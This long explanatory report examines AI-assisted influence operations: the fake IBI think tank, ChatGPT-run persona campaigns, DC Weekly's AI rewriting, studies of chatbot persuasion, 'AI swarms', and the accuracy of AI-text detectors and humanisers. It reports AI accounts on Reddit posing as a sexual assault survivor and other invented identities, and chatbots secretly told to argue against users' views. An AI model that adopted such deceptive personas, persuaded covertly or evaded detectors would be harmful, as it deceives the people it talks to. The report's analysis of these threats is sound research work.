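Those signs matter more than the follower counts. Šlerka reports that the index and several IBI studies appeared in reputable media outlets and academic texts. Meta adds that the operators uploaded fabricated papers by fictitious authors to genuine academic hosting sites. A journalist or student who cites the index gives it the backing of a real person, and the citation stays in print after Meta has deleted the Facebook page. But not every mention means that IBI fooled somebody. According to iPress, one journalist who spread its material admitted taking cash for it, then tried to retract the admission.

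### The institute's reply and the Israeli connection

IBI responded the day after OpenAI's report, in a statement about Le Monde's coverage. The Jerusalem Post reports that IBI "strongly rejects" the claims and says it publishes original research and keeps a library of other scholars' work "with full source attribution". It describes Israel as a natural setting for independent thought. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that IBI also argued that citing or using its work does not mean cooperating with it.

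That last argument is reasonable, since strangers in Russia could promote an institute without its knowledge. OpenAI says it can't determine how the operators, the institute and the people in Israel were connected, and Ynet stresses that the operators' use of IBI doesn't prove that Moscow created or controlled it. But the claim of full attribution is false, as the Howell article shows. Brandt notes that nobody signed the statement, that IBI names no founder or leader, and that the reply did not address UNICEF's denial.

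Later reporting has strengthened the Russian link. According to Ynet, Der Spiegel had already connected IBI to Dor Moriah, an Israeli charity with alleged ties to Russia's foreign ministry. Šlerka cites leaked documents in which the Social Design Agency, a Moscow propaganda firm, was planning influence operations as early as 2024. The VSquare investigation linked IBI's founders to Alexei Martynov, whom Estonian authorities suspected of hostile intelligence work.

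Five days before Israel's legislative election, *Write like a 38-year-old Israeli woman* (Lyndell and Aronov, 2026) described invented "expert centres" as part of a Kremlin campaign in the country. According to The Insider's *Kremlin-linked Israeli “think tank” turns into a boxer-shorts parody* (2026), within hours somebody had replaced IBI's analysis and rankings with pictures of Ilya Gambashidze, the head of a Kremlin-linked disinformation operation, in boxer shorts.

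### Invented fans for a YouTuber

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT users, probably in China, who did much less to back up their posts. The first group probably worked for a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients. Its members posed as ordinary Americans on X and complained that AI data centres were raising electricity bills, linking to genuine news stories.

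They also invented Chinese immigrants living in the US, including students, mothers, clerks and investors, and asked ChatGPT to write messages encouraging a YouTuber, a former Chinese police officer in the US, to talk about the failures of American policy. OpenAI thinks this is new. The tactic resembles the trade in expert comment, because a persona has to convince only one person, who already has an audience. A dozen apparent fans making the same request would also create a small false consensus. OpenAI doesn't report that anyone acted on the messages.

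The second group generated short comments and cartoons attacking American tariffs, and asked for cartoons that showed Donald Trump but not China's leader, Xi Jinping. Its X accounts appeared to belong to a wider network that spread false claims about a theft of ChatGPT users' data.

Most of the posts got little or no visible response. OpenAI rated the activity Category One, which covers campaigns on a single platform that reach nobody outside it. OpenAI is not neutral, since it needs data centres and was itself a target, but reporting that the campaign had little reach did not help it look like a victim.

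The first group also used ChatGPT to polish its work reports, which described plans for building credible, long-lasting accounts. If clients judge a contractor by such reports, it can stay in business even if its accounts have no audience.

### DC Weekly's switch to AI

OpenAI sees operators only once they use a language model, so its cases can't show what the model adds to a campaign. DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet, allows a before-and-after comparison. In December 2023 the BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed it as part of a Russian operation. In *Generative propaganda*, a peer-reviewed study in *PNAS Nexus*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) used the site's archive to examine what changed when it adopted AI.

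DC Weekly's switch to AI-generated text can be dated to 20 September 2023. Until then, every story was copied word for word from a few other sites, chiefly The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT, with DC Weekly's name replacing the original. From that day the wording was new, but the facts, quotations and pictures still matched stories published elsewhere on the same day. One of the first articles after the switch ended with a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. Others included leftover instructions, such as a note that the article favoured Republicans.

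The researchers examined 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the switch, DC Weekly published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in its busier period beforehand. Output had dropped in the two months just before the switch, so comparing with those months would have exaggerated the effect. The operators also had the model score source articles for importance, presumably to help choose which to rewrite.

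To measure breadth, Wack and colleagues used software that sorts words into 28 topics and estimates the share *p_i* of each article that belongs to topic *i*. They then calculated each article's entropy:

H = −Σ p_i log p_i

An article on a single topic scores 0, and one split evenly between two topics scores 0.69 with natural logarithms. The average score rose from 0.29 to 0.45, which means that articles became more mixed on average. Wack and colleagues interpret the rise as a wider range of topics on the site, but a site with 28 articles on 28 different subjects would also average 0. Better evidence of a wider range comes from a second classifier, which found more coverage of guns, crime and international news in October than in June. DC Weekly also began to draw on Fox News, probably because a model could now add the slant that the operators wanted.

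In the last part of the study, the team showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from a set of ten from each period. Each person read either the copied or the rewritten kind. Both kinds made readers much more likely to agree with the article's main claim. The copied articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Readers rated the website's credibility almost the same either way, with a gap of 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1.

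The rewritten articles therefore did about as well as propaganda by human writers in a test where people had to read them. The test used only twenty articles on one subject, so it is weak evidence for any broader claim. Wack says in *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* (Dolan, 2025) that the results don't apply to campaigns in other contexts. Wack and colleagues also can't rule out that the operators hired staff or changed their plans in September 2023.

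DC Weekly's greatest success came from a few of its stories. It helped to launder more than a dozen invented stories, mostly about Ukrainian corruption. Tens of thousands of social media users, and some members of the US Congress, repeated a claim that President Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts. The other articles probably served to make the site look like a newspaper, as the copied research made IBI look like a research institute.

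### Fewer posts from more human accounts

Two Six Technologies, an American contractor, trained software to find covert pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X. According to its *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, these accounts posted half as much in 2026 as in 2024. The number of active accounts stayed between 5,000 and 11,000 for each country, and operators reused old accounts for new campaigns instead of creating new ones.

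The accounts also began to behave more like people. They posted more slowly, and more of the pro-Russian ones went quiet for a long stretch each day, as if asleep. Among pro-Russian accounts, the share of original posts with images more than quadrupled, and the median number of languages per account rose from two to six. Two Six thinks AI probably translated the posts and made some of the images, but it infers this from the posts, without access to the tools.

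The software's average precision was 86%, so about one in seven of the accounts it flagged was probably genuine, and it missed about 17% of known covert ones. It is most likely to miss the accounts that imitate people best, so some of the fall in volume could reflect accounts it no longer detects. Two Six also left out accounts that push a single story and those that never mention Russia, Ukraine or China.

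In *Cheap Tricks*, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) of Graphika, a company that maps online networks, reviewed well-known campaigns and found that AI had made them faster and larger but rarely better. A Chinese network that rewrote state television articles for supposedly independent sites left the broadcaster's logo on some of the pictures. CopyCop, a Russian operation that uses language models to rewrite news, set up more than 200 websites in 2025, but its posts got little engagement.

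The two findings are compatible, because a network can publish more on websites while its X accounts post less. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy could also choose only from campaigns that investigators had already caught, and sloppy campaigns are easier to catch. Meta's sample has a similar bias. Every covert network in its August report used generative AI in some form, but Meta says it finds networks mainly through account behaviour and technical traces, so this result is less likely to come from searching for bad AI pictures.

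### What engagement counts can show

All these campaigns got little engagement. The typical account in Two Six's data got one like, share or reply for every three to 50 posts. But each year about 15 pro-Russian accounts had tens of thousands of followers and averaged 17 to 22 responses per post, and they wrote much of what the others shared.

A rough formula for a campaign's influence is

influence = people reached × average change in their views

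Engagement counts measure the first term poorly and don't measure the second. Most people who see a post don't react to it, so views are a better guide than likes, and an account can have far fewer followers than views or likes. The IBI operators spent about $6,400 on Meta adverts. That would have bought some 400,000 to 600,000 showings at the $10 to $17 per thousand that Indicator estimated for Kilo's adverts, although the pages had only about 200 followers. This estimate doesn't show whether anyone remembered the adverts.

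High view and like counts can also mislead, because operators can buy them. Shadow Play, a group of at least 30 pro-Chinese YouTube channels, had 120 million views, but Sadek and Fulde-Hardy found little sign of organic engagement. Wack and colleagues' survey measures the second term for DC Weekly but can't measure the first.

Public counts also leave out readers who see the material elsewhere. OpenAI's February 2026 report described a Russian campaign in Africa that spread articles through fake think-tank sites. Vanguard, a Nigerian newspaper, reports that the news portal MSN republished some of the articles as expert analysis. Other sites may be meant for chatbots. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, cites Bloomberg's account of leaked Russian plans for fictitious think tanks. One of these, the World Center for Strategic Studies, rewrites reputable articles and changes their conclusions.

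Israel is doing this as well as Russia. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* describes the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, which an American advertising firm runs with Israeli government money. The institute published more than 100 AI-written articles in its first month, apparently to influence chatbots' answers. Counting likes would not measure any effect on those answers.

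Each company also sees only its own part of a campaign. OpenAI could read the operators' prompts but not Meta's advertising records, and Meta found the IBI network only after a tip from OpenAI. None of the X accounts that spread the claims about stolen ChatGPT data seems to have posted text from OpenAI's models. OpenAI connected them to the Chinese group because they reposted the group's messages and quoted the same tweet within a few hours.

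Brandt wants AI companies to publish threat reports as regularly as social media companies do. These reports would still cover only people who use those companies' services. OpenAI says China's strategy for covert online operations emphasises Chinese open models that operators run on their own machines, where OpenAI cannot ban accounts or read prompts.

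## Testing many versions of a message

The people behind IBI could count followers and views, but they couldn't see whether anyone had changed their mind. On ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum that Olejnik took threads from, users record this by awarding a "delta" to a reply that changes their view. Starting in late 2024, researchers at the University of Zurich spent four months posting AI-written replies there from 34 accounts, without telling the users or the moderators.

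### The Zurich experiment

Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed the archive that the moderators later released, 1,532 comments by 33 accounts. In 43% of the comments, the account claimed an identity to give its argument more weight. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, the accounts posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. Readers of an anonymous forum can't check such claims, and few would ask a survivor for proof.

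The researchers compared three ways of writing replies. The first was generic. The second tailored the reply to the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model guessed from their old posts. The third used a version of GPT-4o trained further on comments that had won deltas. For each post, the system wrote 16 candidate replies, ran a tournament between them judged by a language model, and posted the winner after a random delay. Willison reports in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that the researchers read the comments before they went up.

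The researchers withdrew their draft paper and decided not to publish the results. Publicly reported totals range from 6 to 12 deltas per account, but without a figure for people who replied to similar posts, they can't show whether the AI did well. The archive also doesn't record which method produced which comment, so outsiders can't tell whether tailoring helped. Even a good result would have been hard to apply elsewhere, because people on ChangeMyView have asked others to argue with them. Reddit's spam filters eventually hid 21 of the 34 accounts.

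The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told users on 26 April. In an email quoted in eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*, the researchers apologised for breaking the forum's ban on AI-generated comments but argued that the subject was important enough to justify the study "even if it meant disobeying the rules". The moderators disagreed, pointing out that OpenAI had studied persuasion with the forum's data without experimenting on people who hadn't consented, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025).

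Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias of the Coalition for Independent Technology Research also called the experiment unethical, in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*. The university stood by its approval of the study but warned the lead researcher, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Reddit banned the accounts. Its top lawyer, Ben Lee, said the company was considering legal action, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

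The researchers' concern about realism was reasonable, since people may react differently when they know a machine is trying to persuade them. But some users had discussed rape and racism with people who did not exist, and no findings were published.

### How much the best version gains

Writing 16 replies and posting one helps only if some replies are more persuasive than others and the sender can tell which. Senders usually find out through variant testing, which means showing different versions of a message to different people and keeping the ones that work best.

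Suppose the true effects of the possible versions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of τ percentage points. Someone who could measure every effect perfectly and kept the best of *k* versions would, on average, beat the average version by τ × m(k), where m(k) is the expected largest of *k* random draws from a standard bell curve. If τ is one point, the gain is 1.54 points with 10 versions, 2.51 with 100 and 3.24 with 1,000. Testing 1,000 versions instead of 10 only about doubles the gain, because exceptional versions are rare.

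Real measurements are noisy. Suppose *V* people see the versions, each version gets an equal share of n = V/k views, and about half of the people respond with a yes. Chance then gives each version's measured score a standard error of s = 50/√n points, so the scores spread out more widely than the true effects, with a standard deviation of √(τ² + s²). The apparent winner leads the average by m(k) × √(τ² + s²), but only a fraction τ²/(τ² + s²) of that lead is real. Multiplying the two gives

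real gain = m(k) × τ² / √(τ² + s²)

With 100,000 views and τ at one point, the results are as follows.

| Versions | Views each | Standard error | Winner's apparent lead | Winner's real lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.5 points | 1.7 points | 1.4 points |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1.6 points | 4.7 points | 1.3 points |
| 1,000 | 100 | 5 points | 16.5 points | 0.6 points |

With 1,000 versions, the top version wins mostly by luck. Believing its 16-point lead would be the same mistake as trusting the one forecaster in 1,024 who got ten calls right by guessing. Testing about 30 versions is best for this audience and gains roughly 1.5 points.

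At one cent per machine-written draft, the midpoint of Musser's cost model, 1,000 versions cost $10. Showing them 100,000 times would cost $1,000 to $1,700 at the rate Indicator estimated for Kilo's adverts. To raise the gain from 1,000 versions to 2.9 points, the sender would need 10 million views, which would cost $100,000 to $170,000 at the same rate. The gain is therefore limited by the size of the audience, and cheaper writing does little to increase it.

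Adaptive testing gets more from the same audience by dropping weak versions early. If 100 versions get 500 views each and the best ten then get another 5,000 each, the total is still 100,000 views, but the gain is about 1.8 points instead of 1.3.

The formula assumes that no version is far better than the rest. If a few are, testing many ideas on small samples is more useful, according to earlier research summarised in *False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (2026). *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) found that even when the effects of different versions follow an ordinary bell curve, a company with 250 million users to divide among its tests should run far more tests than is usual, though beyond some point adding more reduces the value. A covert network with 200 followers has too few people to divide among many tests.

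The gain also shrinks quickly when the versions differ little. If τ is 0.3 points instead of 1, testing ten versions with 10,000 views each gains only about a quarter of a point. People scrolling through a feed also don't report whether they now agree with a post, so a sender usually has to go by clicks and likes, and a message that gets more likes may not change more minds.

Political campaigns were testing adverts in experiments before they had language models. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments in which American campaigns had tested 617 adverts on more than 500,000 people, or roughly 800 people per advert, including control groups. The tests were useful because it was hard to predict which adverts would persuade. But the paper found that the benefits went mainly to campaigns that could afford to show the winning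 advert widely.

### What made chatbots persuasive

A model can also stand in for the audience, as the judge did in Zurich. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues trained a model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This made open models 2.3 points more persuasive on a 100-point scale of agreement, but commercial models only about 0.6 points more persuasive. The researchers suggest that the commercial models' replies were too similar for choosing among them to help much, which corresponds to a small τ in the formula.

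A study published in *Science* in December 2025 tested whether chatbots running on 19 models could change the views of 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement before and after talking to a chatbot. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average and typically moved people by 9.4 points compared with a control group. Talking to a chatbot moved people 41% to 52% more than reading a 200-word message by the same model. After a month, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

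| What the researchers varied | Gain in persuasion |
|---|---|
| Newer company training of GPT-4o, at the same size | 3.5 points |
| Choosing replies with the prediction model (open models) | 2.3 points |
| Telling the chatbot to use facts and evidence | 2.3 points |
| Training with ten times as much computing power | 1.6 points |
| Tailoring to the individual | 0.4 points |

The small gain from tailoring matters because fears about AI persuasion often centre on messages built from personal data. Giving people more information worked better. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the differences between conditions.

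More claims also meant more false ones. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. They estimated that combining the most persuasive settings would shift people's views by 15.9 points, with nearly 30% of claims inaccurate. The errors seem to be a by-product, since an open model was no more persuasive when the researchers told it to make up information. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the researchers, says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

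In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) assigned people to talk to a chatbot that argued for a leading candidate in the American, Canadian or Polish election. They ran a further experiment on a Massachusetts vote about psychedelic drugs. More than 2,000 people took part in the American experiment. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris after about six minutes with a chatbot. The effects were larger than those usually found for video adverts, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

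Participants knew the chatbots would try to persuade them. Two political scientists point out in a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025) that the chatbots also made inaccurate claims unevenly, even when told to be truthful.

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) ran two experiments with 19,145 people. Chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay lower in-state college fees by about 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 points for a real campaign advert. Instructing the chatbots to use information made Claude and Grok more persuasive but made OpenAI's models much less persuasive, so an instruction that works on one model may fail on another.

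Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested chatbots against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and averaged eight hours of paid preparation, but the chatbots still out-persuaded them by 4.6 points. When the researchers limited a chatbot to replies of about 51 words, sent after about 92 seconds, it only matched the debaters, who by then had also been coached.

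Even so, a chatbot that ties with champion debaters while writing at their speed is formidable, especially since one operator can run many at once. But the chatbots' advantage over people came from long, fast replies, and social media leaves little room for either. The median Zurich comment had 226 words, which is long for a post but shorter than the chatbots' average reply of 294 words in the debating study.

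### The price of a persuaded voter

Campaigns have to pay to reach people before they can persuade them. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with conventional adverts. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, reports that the version published in 2026 gives $48 to $75 for a chatbot.

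Chen and colleagues based their estimate for adverts on an experiment in which a video raised support for a policy by about 5 percentage points, measured a month later. They assumed that a YouTube advert would have only 1% of that effect, because real viewers pay less attention than people in a survey. The advert would then persuade 0.05% of viewers, so at 5 cents a showing, each persuaded voter would cost $0.05 / 0.0005 = $100.

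For chatbots, the researchers measured the cost of getting someone to talk to one and assumed that 5% of those who did would change their minds.

| How people came to the chatbot | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook or Instagram advert | $3.68 | $74 |
| The same, with a $1 reward | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific, a site for paid survey-takers | $2.39 | $48 |

Running the chatbot cost about 5 cents per conversation, or 1% to 2% of the total, and the rest was the cost of finding people willing to talk.

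The comparison depends heavily on treating the two methods differently. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of an advert's effect would survive in the real world and used the lowest answer, 1%, but they did not reduce the chatbot's effect at all. With the median answer, 14%, advertising would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. If chatbots also kept only 14% of their effect, they would cost about $340 to $530. The researchers acknowledge the imbalance, and today's more persuasive models would narrow the cost gap, but the estimate is still weak evidence that chatbots are cheaper.

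There is better evidence that chatbots are harder to use at scale. Of 8,253 people who saw the advert offering a reward, only 73 sent the chatbot two or more messages. Talking to all of Prolific's 110,000 or so American users would win about 5,500 votes. YouTube estimated that a month of adverts could reach 42 million people. That would win about 21,000 votes if 1% of them talked to the chatbot, as the researchers assumed, or some 290,000 using the experts' median estimate.

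### From a paid survey to ordinary use

A paid participant in a survey experiment reads the whole message, stays on one subject and gives an opinion minutes later. Someone scrolling through a feed may skip the message or see replies that disagree with it, and won't decide how to vote until weeks later, when much of the effect has faded. Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to see. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, criticise the reliance on short survey experiments.

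*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) is the best test so far of persuasion in everyday chatbot use. The researchers built a chatbot that could do most of what ChatGPT does and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some voters' chatbots had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other voters used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

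Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, at the edge of what the experiment could detect, while one open conversation moved them by 0.36. If the policy were on a ballot, these shifts would move the vote by about 1 and 21 percentage points, though the first figure could easily be zero.

Velez and colleagues conclude that persuasive conversations rarely happen on their own. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the secretly instructed chatbot had heard it mention a basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to encourage these conversations, but 40% of the group still never heard a mention.

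However, lack of exposure can't explain the whole difference. Even if the entire effect came from the 60% who heard a mention, it would be only about 0.06 standard deviations for each of them, a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. The chatbot could bring up a basic income only in passing and at most once in a relevant conversation, so even people who heard the mention got a much weaker argument. In a separate test, the researchers asked people to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to present it favourably, and opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations. The subject was different, but this suggests that getting people to talk about an issue at length matters more than whether they know the chatbot has an agenda.

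The experiment wasn't quite ordinary use, since the researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. It also dealt with a company steering its own chatbot, which is a different threat from fake accounts on a forum. But it shows that researchers don't have to approach strangers on a forum, as the Zurich researchers did, to get much closer to real life than a ten-minute survey.

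### AI swarms

Most of these experiments tested one chatbot talking to one person. In January 2026, 22 researchers from several fields argued in *Science* that the greater danger comes from many AI accounts working together. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, an earlier version of the article, define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that does five things:

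- keeps persistent identities and memories
- works towards shared goals while varying its tone and content
- adapts in real time to engagement and to people's replies
- needs little human supervision
- can operate on several platforms

Synthetic consensus works because people often judge an opinion by how many others seem to hold it. A swarm of AI-run accounts could post the same view in communities that have little contact with each other, using different reasons and slang in each, so that the agreement seems independent.

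Schroeder and colleagues say they separate documented trends from projections, and they call their routes to harm conditional. Much of what the article says about current campaigns is well supported, including the use of AI to produce more propaganda without losing credibility, which the DC Weekly study found. The swarm itself is a forecast, and none of the covert networks that OpenAI, Meta and Graphika described did all five things. IBI's operators, for example, wrote the prompts themselves.

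The article also predicts that swarms might run "millions of micro-A/B tests" and spread the winners at machine speed. Software could set up that many tests, but it would struggle to find enough readers. Reliably detecting a one-percentage-point difference between two messages that each persuade about half their readers takes about 40,000 views of each. A thousand such tests an hour would need about 80 million views an hour. A swarm could instead look for larger differences or test for likes, but testing for likes would show which messages get likes rather than which ones persuade readers.

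### Researchers who expect small effects

Schroeder and colleagues cite Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign to show how limited human-run operations were. One per cent of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think AI could overcome the limits on cost, speed and adaptation that held such campaigns back. But the same figures suggest that the campaign's main problem was that it reached few people, which AI-written text doesn't fix. Campaigns that do reach voters often have little effect either. Across 49 field experiments on American campaigning, the best estimate of the effect of contact and advertising on people's choice of candidate in general elections was zero.

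Velez and colleagues expect hidden persuasion to remain weak, and think a company that wanted to change many minds would have to do it openly, where regulators and customers could object. Hackenburg and colleagues wrote in their 2025 study that it was unclear whether people would sit through long political conversations without being paid. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain called that study and the *Nature* paper methodologically strong, but agreed that chatbots are not "superhuman persuaders" in a psychological sense and work by supplying dense information. The later contest with the debaters fits that explanation, though the reason a chatbot wins may matter little to the person it persuades.

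Small average effects can still decide a close election. The one-point shift in the Velez experiment would matter a great deal to a campaign if it were real and applied to hundreds of millions of chatbot users, but a covert network has no captive audience of that kind.

The sceptics' evidence is weakest on synthetic consensus. The chatbot experiments measured how well one speaker persuades. A swarm would instead work by making an opinion look common, which needs only short comments and no conversation. The Zurich experiment didn't test this either, because its accounts posted almost all their comments in separate threads. A realistic test would have to surround people on a real forum with accounts that agree with one another, which would raise the same ethical objections as the Zurich experiment, on a larger scale.

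## Detecting AI-written text and recording where content came from

ChangeMyView forbids AI-generated comments, yet its moderators found out about the Zurich replies only when the researchers told them. To look for AI-written text themselves, moderators, editors and review sites can run software that compares a text with known AI output, test for a hidden pattern that some models leave in their writing, or read a signed record attached to the file. Only the comparison software works without help from whoever made the text.

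### How a detector scores a text

Most detectors are classifiers, programs that learn to sort things from labelled examples. The developer collects text written by people, has language models write on similar subjects, and trains the program to give the machine-written examples higher scores. A new text gets a score *s* between 0 and 1, and the detector labels it AI-written if *s* reaches a threshold τ. The false-positive rate is the share of human texts it wrongly flags, and the false-negative rate is the share of AI texts it misses. Raising τ reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

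According to the research group Epoch AI, the detector GPTZero measures perplexity, which is how surprising the word choices are, and how much that surprise varies. Language models tend to choose likely words, so their writing usually has low perplexity. Pangram, a rival detector, is a neural network that doesn't use perplexity. Its developers repeatedly train it on human texts that are easy to mistake for AI. It scores a text in segments and combines the scores, according to *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025).

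An AI detector gives only a score, whereas a plagiarism checker can show the copied page. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out that nobody can check such a score against evidence. It also notes anecdotal reports that both people and detectors mistake autistic writers' style for AI.

### Accuracy in independent tests

*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) lists vendors' own accuracy claims, including 99.98% on AI-generated text for Pangram and an average of 99.76% for GPTZero.

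*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) provides the best independent evidence on detecting AI-written reviews. The study took 1,992 human-written passages from before 2020, including 200 Amazon reviews averaging 80 words, and had each of four language models write matching ones. On novel extracts and CVs, three commercial detectors wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5% of the human texts. On Amazon reviews the rate was 0.5% for Pangram, 1.7% for Originality.ai and 2.4% for GPTZero. RoBERTa, a free detector, flagged 31%.

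These figures overstate the detectors' accuracy, because Jabarian and Imas chose the thresholds that gave the best results on those same texts. With a threshold of 0.5 for every kind of text, Originality.ai missed 3% to 37% of the AI passages, depending on the model that wrote them. Pangram missed 1% to 3%. On Amazon reviews of under 50 words, Pangram wrongly flagged about 2% and GPTZero 3%, while Originality.ai returned no score for some of the short texts. Checking 1,000 short passages cost about $1.60 with Pangram and $4 with GPTZero, so a review site could easily afford it.

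Epoch AI tested the three commercial detectors on newer models in June 2026. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of 495 passages by well-known human writers, and Originality.ai flagged 4%. All three caught at least 99% of the text that models wrote from a simple prompt. But when Epoch gave the models five passages by an author to imitate, Pangram missed 10% of the results, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. For scientific writing, the detectors missed between 24% and 29%. The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style* comments that a low false-alarm rate is a poor guide to how much AI text a detector misses.

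Some companies also sell "humanisers", programs that rewrite AI-generated text to look human-written. In Jabarian and Imas's test of one humaniser, GPTZero missed about half or more of the rewritten passages in most genres, while Pangram still detected nearly all the long ones. These rates may soon be out of date because detectors, models and humanisers all change.

A detector that makes no errors in a test may still make errors on other texts. If it classifies *n* independent texts correctly, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found that Pangram and GPTZero correctly classified all 200 human texts in its sample, which is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 1.5%. The same calculation gives 0.6% for Epoch's 495 passages, but these came from only 99 authors and so aren't fully independent, which makes the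 actual upper limit higher.

The detectors also disagree more on real articles than these tests suggest. The newspaper study used GPTZero to check 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 500 that it had labelled human. The two detectors disagreed on 118 of the 1,000 articles. In 108 of those cases, Pangram had labelled the article AI-generated and GPTZero labelled it human. Nobody knows which was right, and some articles may combine human and machine writing.

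Pangram and GPTZero both have a "mixed" verdict for such cases, but it is less reliable than their "AI" verdict. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested them on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed, and very few got an "AI" verdict. Counting "mixed" verdicts as AI greatly raised Pangram's false-positive rate. Doing the same for GPTZero while also accepting low-confidence verdicts raised its rate about tenfold.

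### Why rare fakes make detectors less reliable

Suppose a site has 10,000 reviews, of which 5% are fake, and a detector that catches 80% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of genuine reviews. It flags 400 of the 500 fakes and 95 of the 9,500 genuine reviews, so a flag is right about 81% of the time. If only 1% are fake, it flags 80 fakes and 99 genuine reviews, and is right about 45% of the time. The detector is equally good in both cases, but the base rate has changed. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *d* the share of fakes the detector catches and *f* its false-positive rate, a flagged item is fake with probability

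d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

The next table applies the formula to Jabarian and Imas's results for Amazon reviews, averaged over the four models. The variable *b* is the share of reviews that AI wrote, because the detectors are designed to detect AI-written text.

| Detector | Caught | Wrongly flagged | Flags that are right if AI wrote 5% | If AI wrote 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 99.6% | 0.5% | 91% | 67% |
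| Originality.ai | 99.1% | 1.7% | 75% | 37% |
| GPTZero | 96.8% | 2.4% | 68% | 29% |
| RoBERTa | 66% | 31% | 10% | 2% |

If AI had written only 1% of a site's reviews, about a third of the reviews that even Pangram flagged would be written by people. A site could reasonably treat a flag as a reason to check the reviewer's account, but not as proof that AI wrote the review.

Platforms can detect AI-written text more reliably by checking many posts from one account. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of human reviews at random, the chance that it flags five or more of an honest person's 20 reviews is about one in 700,000. But errors are probably not random, because someone whose style resembles a chatbot's in one review is likely to write that way in the next.

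### Non-native writers and polished drafts

*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes a 2023 study that ran seven detectors on essays for TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. The detectors wrongly attributed more than half of these essays to AI, but were almost perfect on essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds. The TOEFL essays that all seven got wrong had lower perplexity, probably because their writers knew fewer words. When the researchers had ChatGPT improve the vocabulary in the TOEFL essays, the detectors flagged far fewer of them.

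The result is old and may not apply to today's detectors. Turnitin, which sells detection software to universities, said after the study that its own false positives were significantly higher for non-native writers only in texts under 300 words. Even if that claim is right, it would not help non-native speakers who write reviews, since almost all reviews are shorter than that.

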